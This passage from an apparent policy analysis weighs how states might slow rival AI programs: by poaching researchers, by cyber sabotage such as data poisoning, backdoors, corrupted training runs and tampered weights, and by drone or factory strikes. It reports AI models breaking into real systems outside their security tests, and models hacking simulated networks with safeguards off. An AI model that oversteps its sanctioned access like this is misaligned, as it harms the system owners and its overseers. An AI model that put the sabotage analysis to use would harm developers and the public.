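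| Loss | Short-run fall in output | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent of scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | Still visible in 1980 |
| 10 percent of buildings | 0.05 standard deviations | Gone by 1961 |

A standard deviation measures how widely departments differ in output. If their output followed a bell curve, a fall of 0.2 standard deviations would move a department from the middle of the ranking to about the 42nd percentile, and a fall of 0.05 would move it to about the 48th. Losing a tenth of the scientists did four times as much harm at first as losing a tenth of the buildings, and the harm from losing scientists lasted more than four decades.

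The damage lasted partly because good scientists attract other good scientists. Departments that had lost eminent people later hired weaker ones, who attracted fewer strong colleagues. A rebuilt laboratory doesn't have this problem and may even be better than the one it replaced.

### How much of this applies to AI?

The effect of reputation on hiring probably does carry over. Researchers say they choose employers partly for their colleagues and for the influence they will have over what gets built, so a company that loses its best-known people may have more trouble recruiting others. The loss would then reduce later hiring too, and as with chips, a reduced supply does more damage the longer it lasts.

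The effect is unlikely to be as large when an AI company loses researchers to a rival. The dismissals removed about 15 percent of the scientists in these fields, a far greater loss than sixteen hires from several companies. The government that dismissed them also prevented universities from hiring anyone like them, while an AI company that loses a researcher can offer the job to almost anyone the next day. OpenAI responded to Meta's offers by reviewing the pay of its whole research team.

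AI research also needs much more equipment than mathematics did in 1933, and the type of equipment matters. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions, which found that scientists who lost specialized equipment produced substantially less for a long time. An office building is easy to replace, but a unique instrument may not be. AI chips fall somewhere in between because they are specialized but mass-produced. The four-to-one ratio from German universities therefore doesn't show whether an attacker should target a rival's researchers or its data centers.

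The 40-year harm that Waldinger found is of little use to an attacker if the AI race ends in five years. In the short run, a loss of 10 percent moved a department only a few places down the ranking. A state that expects to compete for decades has more reason to worry about where the next generation of researchers will want to work.

### What if AI systems do the research?

AI systems do a growing share of the research at leading developers, and a rival cannot hire those systems away. If AI systems come to act as additional researchers, as Chan and colleagues expect, a program's research capacity will depend more on compute and less on its staff.

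A standard economic formula shows how quickly the value of poaching might fall. Suppose research output is proportional to the number of people raised to the power s, where s is the share of the work that people do. Losing a tenth of the staff then costs

1 − 0.9^s.

Output falls by 10 percent if people do all the work, by about 5 percent if they do half, and by about 1 percent if they do a tenth.

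The formula assumes that AI can take over some of what the missing people did. That may be wrong for the last tasks to be automated, such as deciding which problems are worth a large share of the company's compute. If all other work has to wait for those decisions, losing a tenth of the people who make them could still reduce the company's output by 10 percent, however much of the other work AI does.

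According to Axios, some researchers think they have a shrinking amount of time to command a premium for their expertise, because AI may take over more of the work of developing new models. For now, companies compete for the people who could automate that work. Weng reportedly rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Poaching may therefore do the most damage shortly before research is automated, when only a few people know how to set up the process and a delay of weeks could matter most.

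### Could a rival run out of researchers?

Money alone would not stop a determined attacker. At Meta's top rate of $300 million over four years, hiring 500 researchers would cost $37.5 billion a year, about a quarter of the company's planned capital spending for 2026. Losing 500 of its best people at once would hurt any developer badly. But the researchers would have to want to leave, and the target could raise its own offers. The attacker would also have to outbid the target for every replacement, or the target would rebuild its team from other companies, universities and abroad.

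Hiring away researchers would probably not cripple China. Chinese universities train about half of the researchers who publish at NeurIPS, most of them now stay in China, and Beijing can refuse to let the most valuable ones travel. A rival could not remove more than a small share of them without killing them, as attackers have done to scientists in nuclear programs.

The United States is more exposed, mainly to its own decisions. China could encourage researchers to leave by offering good jobs, but only American policy could cause a mass departure. Of the researchers at American institutions in the 2019 NeurIPS sample, 27 percent had earned their first degrees in China. Sheehan and Zhuang describe how visa delays, border searches and failed prosecutions made many Chinese researchers feel unwelcome. If American policy drove out most of those with first degrees from China, the country would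 lose a larger share of its AI researchers than Germany and Austria lost of their scientists in the 1930s, and many would probably go to work for China.

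## Can cyber sabotage stop an AI program?

A competitor that cannot hire away enough of a rival's researchers might still damage the rival's program by breaking into the computers that train and store its models. Cyberattacks are among the milder steps on MAIM's escalation ladder. Barnett and Scher list cyberattacks and model poisoning among the ways to sabotage a rival's AI, but leave open how effective any of these methods would be.

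### What could an attacker damage?

An attacker could poison the data a model learns from by slipping harmful material into it. The model may then perform worse or acquire a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in certain circumstances. The UK's AI Security Institute studied backdoors with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute in 2025 and concluded that poisoning may be easier than researchers had believed.

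An attacker inside the developer's systems could also interfere with the training run, so that the model learns less than it should. How much time and compute the developer loses depends on when someone notices, because it can restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, from before the damage. Suppose a run should take 90 days and the corruption starts on day 30. If engineers notice on day 50 and spend ten days finding the cause, they return to the checkpoint from day 30 and have lost 30 days. If they notice only on day 90, when the finished model does badly on tests, and the search again takes ten days, they have lost 70.

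Engineers usually notice severe damage quickly because they track how fast a model's errors are falling. Subtle damage may go unnoticed for longer, but it leaves the model almost as useful. Backdoors are an exception, since they may not affect ordinary performance at all. An attacker would probably have to spoil two long training runs in a row to reach Delaney's six-month threshold.

Deleting a finished model may achieve less, though it sounds more drastic. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable hard drive. The developer would soon notice the loss and restore a backup, so the attacker would have to destroy every copy, including any on disks not connected to a network. Even then, the developer could train the model again in a few months if its data and code survived. Deletion is useless against a model with public weights, because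 the developer can get a copy from its users.

Altering the stored weights is harder to notice. The standard defense is to compute a short fingerprint of the file, store it elsewhere, and check the file against it before using the model. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The check does not help if the attacker corrupted the model before the developer took the fingerprint.

Computers also control the power and cooling in a data center, so a cyberattack might shut the site down or damage its equipment. The operators would know almost immediately. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think sabotage could halt work at a particular data center almost instantly, but Wildeford and Delaney note that the developer could move training elsewhere. After a simple shutdown, training can resume from the last checkpoint. Damaged equipment can cause a longer delay, because a large power transformer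 can take more than a year to replace.

If an attack idles 40 percent of a program's compute for three months, the program loses as much computing as it would in a complete shutdown of about five weeks. If the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, the delay is only about three weeks. The developer could shorten the delay by renting chips or serving fewer customers for a while.

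Sabotage can also leave a developer unsure what it can trust. If it finds out that someone has been in its systems for months, it may not know which checkpoints, datasets or code are still safe to use. Backups don't help much if nobody knows which ones are clean, and failing to find a backdoor doesn't prove that none exists. The safest response is to retrain the model on data that the developer has checked, which could take months. If the suspect model has written code or produced training data for later models, those are suspect too.

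An attacker might cause some of this doubt just by pretending to have altered something. But a developer in a close race might use the suspect model anyway. The delay would then be short, though the model could be dangerous.

### Does each attack work only once?

Most of these attacks would delay a rival by weeks or a few months, so an attacker that wanted a longer delay would have to keep attacking. The usual objection to repeated attacks is that each one exposes the flaw it used. The victim and other companies then fix the flaw, and the attacker has to find another way in.

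How much this matters depends on how long the search takes. Suppose each attack costs the program half a month of work, and the program then runs undisturbed for m months until the next one. The share of its time that it loses is

0.5 / (m + 0.5).

If the attacker needs three months to find another way in, the program runs at 86 percent of its normal speed and falls behind by less than two months a year. If the attacker needs only two weeks, the program runs at half speed and falls six months behind every year.

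AI could shorten the search, and AISI has measured how well models break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed Cooling Tower, an attack on a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. Data centers use the same general type of control system to run their power and cooling.

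AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates the computers of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier networks had a weakness planted for the models to find, but Zero Energy did not. Two OpenAI models broke into it the first time AISI used it, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

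| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests.

AISI turned off the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The network also had no human defenders. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling."

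The lack of defenders in the test matters much more here than the lack of safeguards, which a state could turn off in its own model anyway. A real AI company has security staff who might notice an intruder and respond. The intruder might have to stay hidden for weeks to corrupt a training run. AISI may be right that the models can do more than they showed, but the test did not measure how well they would do against people trying to stop them.

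Tests on real software and hardware gave less dramatic results. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, the top category. This makes it less certain that GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cyber capability, which requires success against hardened targets without human help. AISI, however, thinks its own results support that rating.

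Still, progress has been fast. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its estimate three months earlier was eight months. Attempts are also getting cheaper. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that a long test on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. The cheaper model is worse at hacking, but a country with no frontier program could afford to run it many times.

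Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, and have been fixing them in large numbers. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes NCSC head Richard Horne as saying that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand in its core in one month. Each fix closes a way into every computer that installs the update, and an attacker may have been saving some of these flaws for later.

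Officials at the NCSC nevertheless expect attackers to benefit more. David Chismon, a senior technologist there, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). Safeguards are part of the problem, because they often stop AI models from helping with legitimate security work. In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

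Discoveries of flaws had risen, but by early November experts had not seen a matching rise in the number that attackers exploited. Later that month, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, but none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were mostly using AI to exploit old weaknesses faster and more cheaply.

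The argument that each attack works only once is weaker when an attacker gets in with a stolen password or through a flaw the victim never fixed, because such an attack doesn't use up anything rare. AI probably already makes repeated attacks on a careless company practical.

A frontier developer should be a harder target, since it can search its own code for bugs with models nobody else has. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a large project might eventually have so many AI systems fixing bugs that even a powerful state could not get in. An attacker whose own AI is several months behind would be at a particular disadvantage. But an attacker needs to find only one opening among all the important systems the developer has to protect.

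### How secure are AI developers?

In 2024, RAND researchers published a scale of five security levels for AI developers. A developer at the highest level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that AI companies are generally believed to be at level 2 or 3, and that quick fixes over a few months would be very unlikely to bring them to level 4 or 5. Their estimate of current levels is an informed impression from 2025, and the companies may have improved since.

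The companies' statements are broadly consistent with it. When Anthropic adopted stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said the new standard did not cover state-sponsored hackers who targeted the company specifically. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had expanded testing of its security controls because it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold.

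The best-known security breaches at AI developers involved theft. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual, who did not reach the systems where it builds its models. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage for copying confidential documents about its AI infrastructure while working on ventures in China. Both companies continued their research after the thefts.

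AI models have also broken into real companies by accident. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models, seems to have been one victim, because OpenAI said in its statement about Astra that the model was not involved in exploiting it. These incidents suggest that some AI companies are easy to break into, but they were not attempts to sabotage anyone's research.

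Nobody has publicly documented a state corrupting a frontier developer's training run or destroying its weights. A state may still have tried, since a company might keep such an attack secret or blame a disappointing model on its own mistakes. States may also be saving their access for a crisis, or may find it more useful for spying.

The record of cyberwar gives some reason to doubt that sabotage would be devastating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars involving countries with advanced cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had a large effect. It is hard to cause damage that is both severe and precisely aimed. The most famous exception is Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program. However, most of this evidence predates the AI models of 2026, which could make precise attacks easier.

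### Why would an intruder destroy what it could steal?

A hacker who can alter a model's weights can often copy them too. Sabotage may reveal the hacker and end their access, while a hacker who only copies the weights can stay hidden and come back for the next model. A country that is behind would therefore usually gain more from stealing the leader's weights than from damaging them. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

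The leader has less to gain from theft and more reason to sabotage its followers. But a follower's best way to recover from sabotage is to steal the leader's models. Suppose a follower is six months behind and sabotage sets it back another six. If it steals a copy of the leader's newest model, the gap between their best models disappears. Even if the follower's own research advances at only half the leader's pace, it takes a year to fall six months behind again. One successful theft a year would keep the follower closer than it was before the attack.

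Stolen weights don't replace a whole program. The thief still needs chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it, and it doesn't get the training data or methods that produced the model unless it steals those too. Theft therefore works well as a remedy for a ruined training run but does little for a data center without power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI systems may supply some of the expertise needed to steal a model and use it.

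Unlike a player shot in a truel, a sabotaged AI program can recover by copying a rival's model, and a third developer makes this even harder to prevent. If the United States sabotaged a Chinese program, China could steal model weights from any American company with weak security, or from a developer in another country. The attacker would have to rely on every frontier developer to guard its weights. China might not even need to steal, because if it lost every model it had, it could download an open-weight one only months behind the frontier and start from there.

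### Could repeated sabotage keep a rival out?

To remove a rival by hacking alone, an attacker would have to keep sabotaging its work until the contest ended. Against the United States, the attacker would have to get into several companies at once, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all build frontier models and keep their own code and backups. If the attack missed one of them, the United States would still have a program at or near the frontier. China also has several strong developers, and many of them publish their weights.

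The victim would also change how it worked after the first serious attack. It could cut its most important computers off from the internet, let fewer employees use them and check its data more carefully. These precautions would make the next attack harder, but they would also slow research, and the slowdown would last longer than the damage from a single attack. If they slowed research by 10 percent, the program would lose a little over a month of progress each year, even without another attack.

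Sabotage has the best chance of removing a rival if AI research becomes largely automated and a lead of a few weeks proves decisive. An attacker could try to keep its access secret and strike at that point, but it would have to recognize when the moment had come. It might also have lost its access by then, because software makers are fixing flaws at record rates and may close today's way in within a year.

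We can't tell from existing tests how likely any of this is. AISI measured whether a model could break into a network and how long that took, but removal depends on how long the victim needs to recover. Researchers could measure recovery time by deliberately damaging a training run, without telling the engineers when or how, and recording how long the engineers take to notice the problem and return to a clean checkpoint.

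## What have drone strikes on data centers done so far?

In two wars in 2026, countries attacked one another's data centers with drones and missiles. The owners have since reported what they restored and when, so some recovery times for kinetic strikes are available.

### Iran's attacks on Amazon

In March, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing and storage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings, disrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage.

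About six months later, in September, AWS gave up on recovering what customers had stored only at two of the three sites, announcing that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" there. By then, most customers had resumed work in other regions, either from backups or by copying data they could still reach. AWS has promised to replace the damaged equipment, so the two sites may reopen.

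On July 21, Iran again hit the Bahrain data center it had already damaged, according to Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN report. The report dates the first attack there to April 30 instead of March. Iran said it had chosen Amazon because the company provides cloud services for American military intelligence. An attacker that wants to stop a rival from rebuilding has to keep hitting the same site, and Iran managed a repeat strike at least once, against a target close to its own coast.

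These attacks don't fit the truel well, because each one harmed both an American company and the Gulf state that hosted it, while a shot in a truel hits only one player.

### What happened to plans for the Gulf?

The damaged sites served ordinary cloud customers, so the attacks did little direct harm to frontier AI. They may have done more harm to the Gulf states' hopes of becoming the world's third AI hub, after the United States and China. CNN puts those states' pledges of AI-related investment with the United States at more than $2 trillion. The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a campus originally envisioned at ten square miles, whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Iran has threatened it by name, and the Council on Foreign Relations says it is now reportedly under review.

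Insurance for data centers has become much more expensive, and some insurers will not cover certain risks. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables that serve them would be targets if fighting resumed.

An attack on three buildings can therefore reduce new investment as well as existing capacity, because investors now expect more attacks. It is unclear how much investment has fallen. Projects under review may still go ahead, and the Gulf governments still have plenty of money and say they remain committed to AI. If companies do go elsewhere, the loss will fall mainly on the host countries. Chips that OpenAI would have used in Abu Dhabi would work just as well in Texas, so moving them would delay OpenAI somewhat but cost the Emirates their chance of becoming a third AI power.

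### Ukraine's attacks on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's data centers too. Russia struck first, disrupting internet access and television broadcasts in Ukraine, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report. Ukraine had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, which limited the damage.

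Russia had made the opposite choice. Its "digital sovereignty" policy requires companies to keep their data inside the country, where Ukrainian drones can reach it. In October Ukraine hit five data centers in eleven days:

| Date | Owner and place | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Complete shutdown |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules knocked out |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Complete shutdown |
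| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | No interruption, by the bank's account |
| October 18 | VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Extent of damage not disclosed |

Yandex suffered most, losing all or part of three of its six data centers. It runs Russia's main search engine along with taxis, maps, email, payments and a cloud business with about 64,000 customers. Courts postponed hearings because they could not reach their databases, and two federal systems that track animal health and pesticides went into emergency mode. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) found disruption in at least six countries.

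The strike on Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, may have caused little disruption because it hit a data center that the Council on Foreign Relations describes as still under construction. Striking an unfinished site reduces future compute without affecting current services, so customers may notice nothing even if the bank has lost a year of building work.

### How quickly did Yandex recover?

On October 12 Yandex's cloud platform was still in emergency mode and short of computing capacity. Yandex was limiting how much additional capacity customers could use and advising them to keep their work and backups elsewhere. It had also arranged for three competitors, VK Cloud, Selectel and K2Cloud, to take over customers quickly. By October 14 critical services were running from reserve sites, though Yandex had not yet restored the damaged equipment, according to the Russian security news site SecurityLab.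 The government was also preparing spare capacity.

Ukrainian drones could also reach the companies providing this help. VK Cloud belongs to the same group as VKontakte, whose data center Ukraine hit on October 18. Nothing indicates that Ukraine chose the target because of VK Cloud's help, but an attacker trying to prevent recovery would have good reason to attack the companies assisting with it.

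Yandex restored the key functions of all its services within weeks, the business daily Vedomosti reported on October 29. On November 10 Yandex announced that it had recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and that the other 2.84 percent was permanently lost. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes.

Yandex Disk, where ordinary users store files and photographs, took longer to restore. Kommersant reported in *«Яндекс» восстановил доступ к 99,5% данных на «Диске» после атак на дата-центры* (2026) that users could access 96 percent of the data on October 28 and 99.55 percent on November 19. On December 2, a technical director at Yandex told a company conference that Disk had lost no data, according to the business site RB.RU. Vedomosti reported that 99.99 percent of files were available by then.

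Hardware is much slower to replace. An IT industry source told Kommersant that new equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider. Others in the market thought large numbers of servers would be nearly impossible to get before the end of the year, partly because Yandex's competitors would be buying them too. Most of the experts in Fortune's report expected repairs to take months, if not years.

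| What the owner lost | Recovery time |
|---|---|
| Key functions of Yandex's services | 18 days after the last strike |
| 97 percent of Yandex's cloud customers' data | 30 days |
| 99.99 percent of files on Yandex Disk | 52 days |
| Damaged equipment at Yandex | Up to six months (forecast) |
| Data held only at two Amazon sites | Not recovered after about six months |

The first three figures come from Yandex, which wants to keep its customers. They are still fairly believable, because users would notice missing files and the company also admitted a permanent loss and withdrew its revenue forecast for the year. The fourth is an estimate from early October that nobody can check before about April 2027.

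The recovery times differ so much because copying data is cheap. Yandex's cloud customers who used its backup tools lost nothing, and the 2.84 percent belonged to customers without backups on the platform. Yandex used to leave customers to turn on backups themselves. It now turns them on by default for new virtual machines and is spreading its cloud over more sites in different regions, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). The head of a Russian industry association also credited the quick recovery to companies keeping synchronized copies in several places, in an interview with the state broadcaster Vesti. The association represents the digital platforms, but the difference in outcomes between customers with and without backups supports the claim.

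### Why are data centers hard to defend?

Data centers are large, fixed buildings full of delicate equipment, and most stand above ground. The average one has covered about 100,000 square feet, and those for frontier AI can be far larger. Data centers need power and network connections, which limits where operators can build them.

An attacker can disable servers without destroying them by cutting off their electricity or cooling. Much of the equipment that supplies both sits outside the main building, so a drone with a fairly small explosive charge can cause lasting damage. At the Amazon sites, the fire-suppression systems added to the damage.

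Philip Wray, an insurance executive quoted by Egypt Independent, sees little that owners can do to harden data centers against bombs and drones. Some Russian operators have nonetheless started to buy anti-drone equipment and strengthen the defenses around their outdoor machinery, and they expect to pass the cost on to customers.

Air defenses can protect data centers, but they are scarce. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group says Russia has too few to cover its huge territory. Russia also has to protect oil refineries, warehouses and military bases, all of which Ukraine has attacked. A country with its AI compute in a few enormous sites could guard each one more heavily than Russia guarded Yandex, but it would lose more whenever an attack got through.

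Companies have mostly relied on redundancy, in which one data center takes over if another fails. That works well against accidents. If each of six data centers has a 1 percent chance of failing in any given week, and the failures are unrelated, three or more will fail in the same week about once in a thousand years. A company could therefore reasonably prepare for the loss of just one, as Yandex had done in its drills. But an attacker can choose to hit several at once, and Ukraine hit three in four days.

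On October 26 Yandex announced that all three of its supercomputers had survived and that it had moved them to safer locations. It needed at most 18 days to get its most valuable machines out of the damaged sites. They were still offline when it made the announcement, and they will need power, cooling and fast connections at their new locations. Still, if an attack knocks out a data center's power supply but leaves the chips intact, the owner may move the chips before the next attack.

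### Did the strikes set Russia back in AI?

Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the strikes leave Russia "far behind in the AI race". Connor Martin, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, expects them to have minimal effect on the global race because Russia was already far behind. He cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that Russia trails the United States and China by as much as three to five years, and attributes the gap to a shortage of advanced chips and the departure of engineers since 2022. Yandex says its supercomputers are unharmed and will go back to training language models, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026).

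Klimarev and Yandex each have an interest in the view they take. Klimarev campaigns against the Kremlin's control of the internet, and heavy damage would help show that forcing companies to keep everything in Russia was a mistake. Yandex has customers and investors to reassure, and no reason to tell Ukraine which attacks worked. Martin urges governments and companies to protect data centers better, and so has a reason to stress how vulnerable they are but not to play down the effect on the race. The Ukrainian government also benefits from making the strikes look effective. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy suggested that they had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, a claim others soon disputed.

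Klimarev and Martin disagree less than they seem to. Martin also thinks the strikes will probably set Russian AI back further, because the supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips that Russia cannot easily replace. But Martin wrote ten days before Yandex announced that the machines had survived. If that is true, Russia has lost the use of these chips for some months, but the loss could last much longer if it is false. Nobody independent seems to have inspected the machines, so the best evidence that they survived would be new models that Yandex could only have trained on them.

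Either way, the amount of compute is tiny by frontier standards. The three supercomputers have a combined capacity of 50.36 petaflops, or about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, in high-precision arithmetic. An A100 can do at most about 2 × 10¹³ of these operations per second, so the machines must contain at least 2,500 A100s and more likely 3,000 to 4,000. For AI work, an A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so together the machines equal roughly 1,000 H100s, compared with about 700,000 at New Carlisle. The three supercomputers would need about 40 years for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

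The estimate leaves out any AI chips in Yandex's other server halls, but those halls are not large either. According to a blog on SecurityLab, Kaluga, the company's biggest data center, has a capacity of 63 megawatts, about a seventeenth of New Carlisle's.

The same numbers give some reason to doubt that the chips are irreplaceable. Smugglers have brought China several hundred times as much compute as Yandex would need to replace them. Russia has less money and fewer suppliers, and its own shortage shows that it has trouble buying chips, but a determined government could probably find a few thousand. Losing the chips would set back Russia's AI, though not permanently. If Yandex kept them, the harm may be little more than the months they spend switched off.

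### Would a frontier developer recover the same way?

Amazon and Yandex mostly had to restore websites, databases and stored files, which they could do at other sites from copies. A frontier developer could protect its models just as easily. Yandex's customers lost data equal in size to about 50,000 models with a trillion weights each.

Chips are harder to replace. Yandex could run its essential services on whatever it had left, but a training run that needs 160,000 H100s won't fit into the spare capacity of other data centers. A developer that lost half its compute would have to slow its research, turn customers away, or rent from competitors who are also short of chips. Suppose it recovered all the missing compute after six months. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, research would run at about 71 percent of its normal pace during that time, and the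 developer would fall a little under two months behind.

Six months may also be the wrong figure for a frontier site. Yandex has to buy servers under sanctions, through several channels, in a country that makes no advanced AI chips. An American developer could order directly from Nvidia, but it might need hundreds of thousands of chips instead of thousands, and as much power as a city uses. Neither war includes an example of rebuilding on that scale.

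Iran and Ukraine used their drones against targets in nearby countries. The largest American data centers are an ocean away from any likely attacker, so hitting most of them would take a far larger operation.

Both sets of strikes also happened during a war, so they are little evidence of whether a state would bomb a rival's AI project in peacetime, as MAIM may require. They are some evidence of how the victim might respond. After Iran bombarded its neighbors' data centers, the United States attacked one of Iran's. After Russia struck data centers in Ukraine, Ukraine knocked out three of Yandex's within a week. A player who is hit in a truel cannot return fire, but in both wars the country that first attacked data centers soon lost the use of some of its own.

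## How long would an all-out attack on computing power delay a great power?

Iran and Ukraine each hit a handful of data centers. To stop the United States or China, an attacker would have to destroy most of the country's compute, and perhaps also the factories that could make replacements. Nobody has tried this, so the best estimates come from models. In a 2026 simulation, even very large attacks on compute delayed either country's progress toward superintelligence by roughly one to five years. Attacks in the last year before superintelligence never delayed it by more than three years.

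### How the simulation works

The simulation's target is the compute a developer would need to train a model of a certain ability. It uses two milestones from the AI Futures Project: a superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. The attacker tries to keep the defender from reaching the target for as long as possible.

The target is measured in "effective compute," which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. If a new method halves the operations needed to reach a given ability, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The defender can therefore approach the target by adding chips or improving its methods.

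The simulation takes the growth of the world's compute from a forecast by the researcher Romeo Dean. It uses Epoch AI's data for the American share and for how each country's compute is spread over its sites. Those data include little about China's total, so China's share comes from estimates by the researchers Zakaria and Corvino. China starts with about 14 percent of the world total, near the top of published estimates, and has 9 percent by the time of the attack. The simulation's author expects the United States to close off some of China's smuggling, legal imports and rented compute before then, and the November 2026 rule on cloud customers is a step in that direction.

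AI methods improve in the way the AI Futures Project's model of software progress describes. Researchers need chips to test ideas and, increasingly, to run AI systems that do research. Destroying chips therefore slows the search for better methods, but it can't undo what the defender has already learned.

In the simulation, a strike destroys part of the defender's compute, and the weakened program continues until it reaches the target. The delay is how much later it gets there than it would have without the strike. The author varied the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hit chip factories, whether the strikes continued, and whether the defender gave its remaining compute to a single developer.

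### Which attacks cause the longest delays?

Destroying between 50 and 90 percent of existing compute, and nothing else, had very little effect, because new chips soon outweighed the loss.

Attacks on chip factories delayed the defender far longer than strikes on data centers did, at best nearly ten times as long. The author counts no more than about ten leading chip and packaging plants, and estimates that losing them would remove over 90 percent of new compute for years. But the attack had to come early, because by the time AI systems were obviously powerful, the defender had already installed most of the chips it needed.

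Hitting data centers and factories together hardly lengthened the maximum delay, but the attack remained effective for longer. A defender that has lost its existing chips depends on new ones, which the attacker has also cut off.

The longest delays came from strikes that never stopped. The attacker destroyed 90 percent of existing compute, then 90 percent of the new compute that came online each month, with most of the factories also destroyed.

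A much simpler calculation gives the same ordering. Suppose that compute would double every nine months without an attack, and that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes. Reaching a milestone that is M months away then takes a fixed amount of research,

∫₀ᴹ √(2^(t/9)) dt.

After an attack, the program has to do the same amount of research with less compute. The table shows how many months late it finishes.

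| What the attacker destroys | Compute after t months | Milestone 1 year away | Milestone 3 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing chips, once | 2^(t/9) − 0.9 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% of new chips | 0.9 + 0.1 · 2^(t/9) | 3 | 17 |
| 90% of existing and new chips | 0.1 · 2^(t/9) | 15 | 25 |
| The same, then 90% of the new chips that still arrive | 0.09 + 0.01 · 2^(t/9) | 27 | 50 |

With three years to go, losing the factories would delay a great power by 17 months, and losing the data centers would delay it by two. With one year to go, neither attack alone would cause a delay of more than four months. The estimates of the longest delays are probably too high, because the calculation assumes that the destroyed factories never reopen.

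The results don't depend much on the square-root assumption. Forethought cites an AI Futures Project estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, whereas the square-root assumption implies about three times. With the higher figure, losing 90 percent of existing and new chips a year before the milestone delays it by 20 months instead of 15.

Attackers therefore face a difficult choice about timing. Attacking early requires hitting fewer targets and does more damage to future supply, but it means starting a war over a technology whose dangers are still largely hypothetical. According to Lawfare, it is debatable whether Xi Jinping and other top Chinese leaders think human-level AI is imminent, though rapid American progress could change their minds. If they waited for proof, they might have little time left to act. In Gan's model, a follower's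 window for responding is the time it needs to catch up minus the time it needs to put a response into effect, and growth in compute shortens that window.

### How many targets would an attacker have to hit?

The simulation's author estimates that an attack would target several dozen data centers and factories, and calls this estimate conservative. A single target might require several strikes, on separate halls or on the grid connection.

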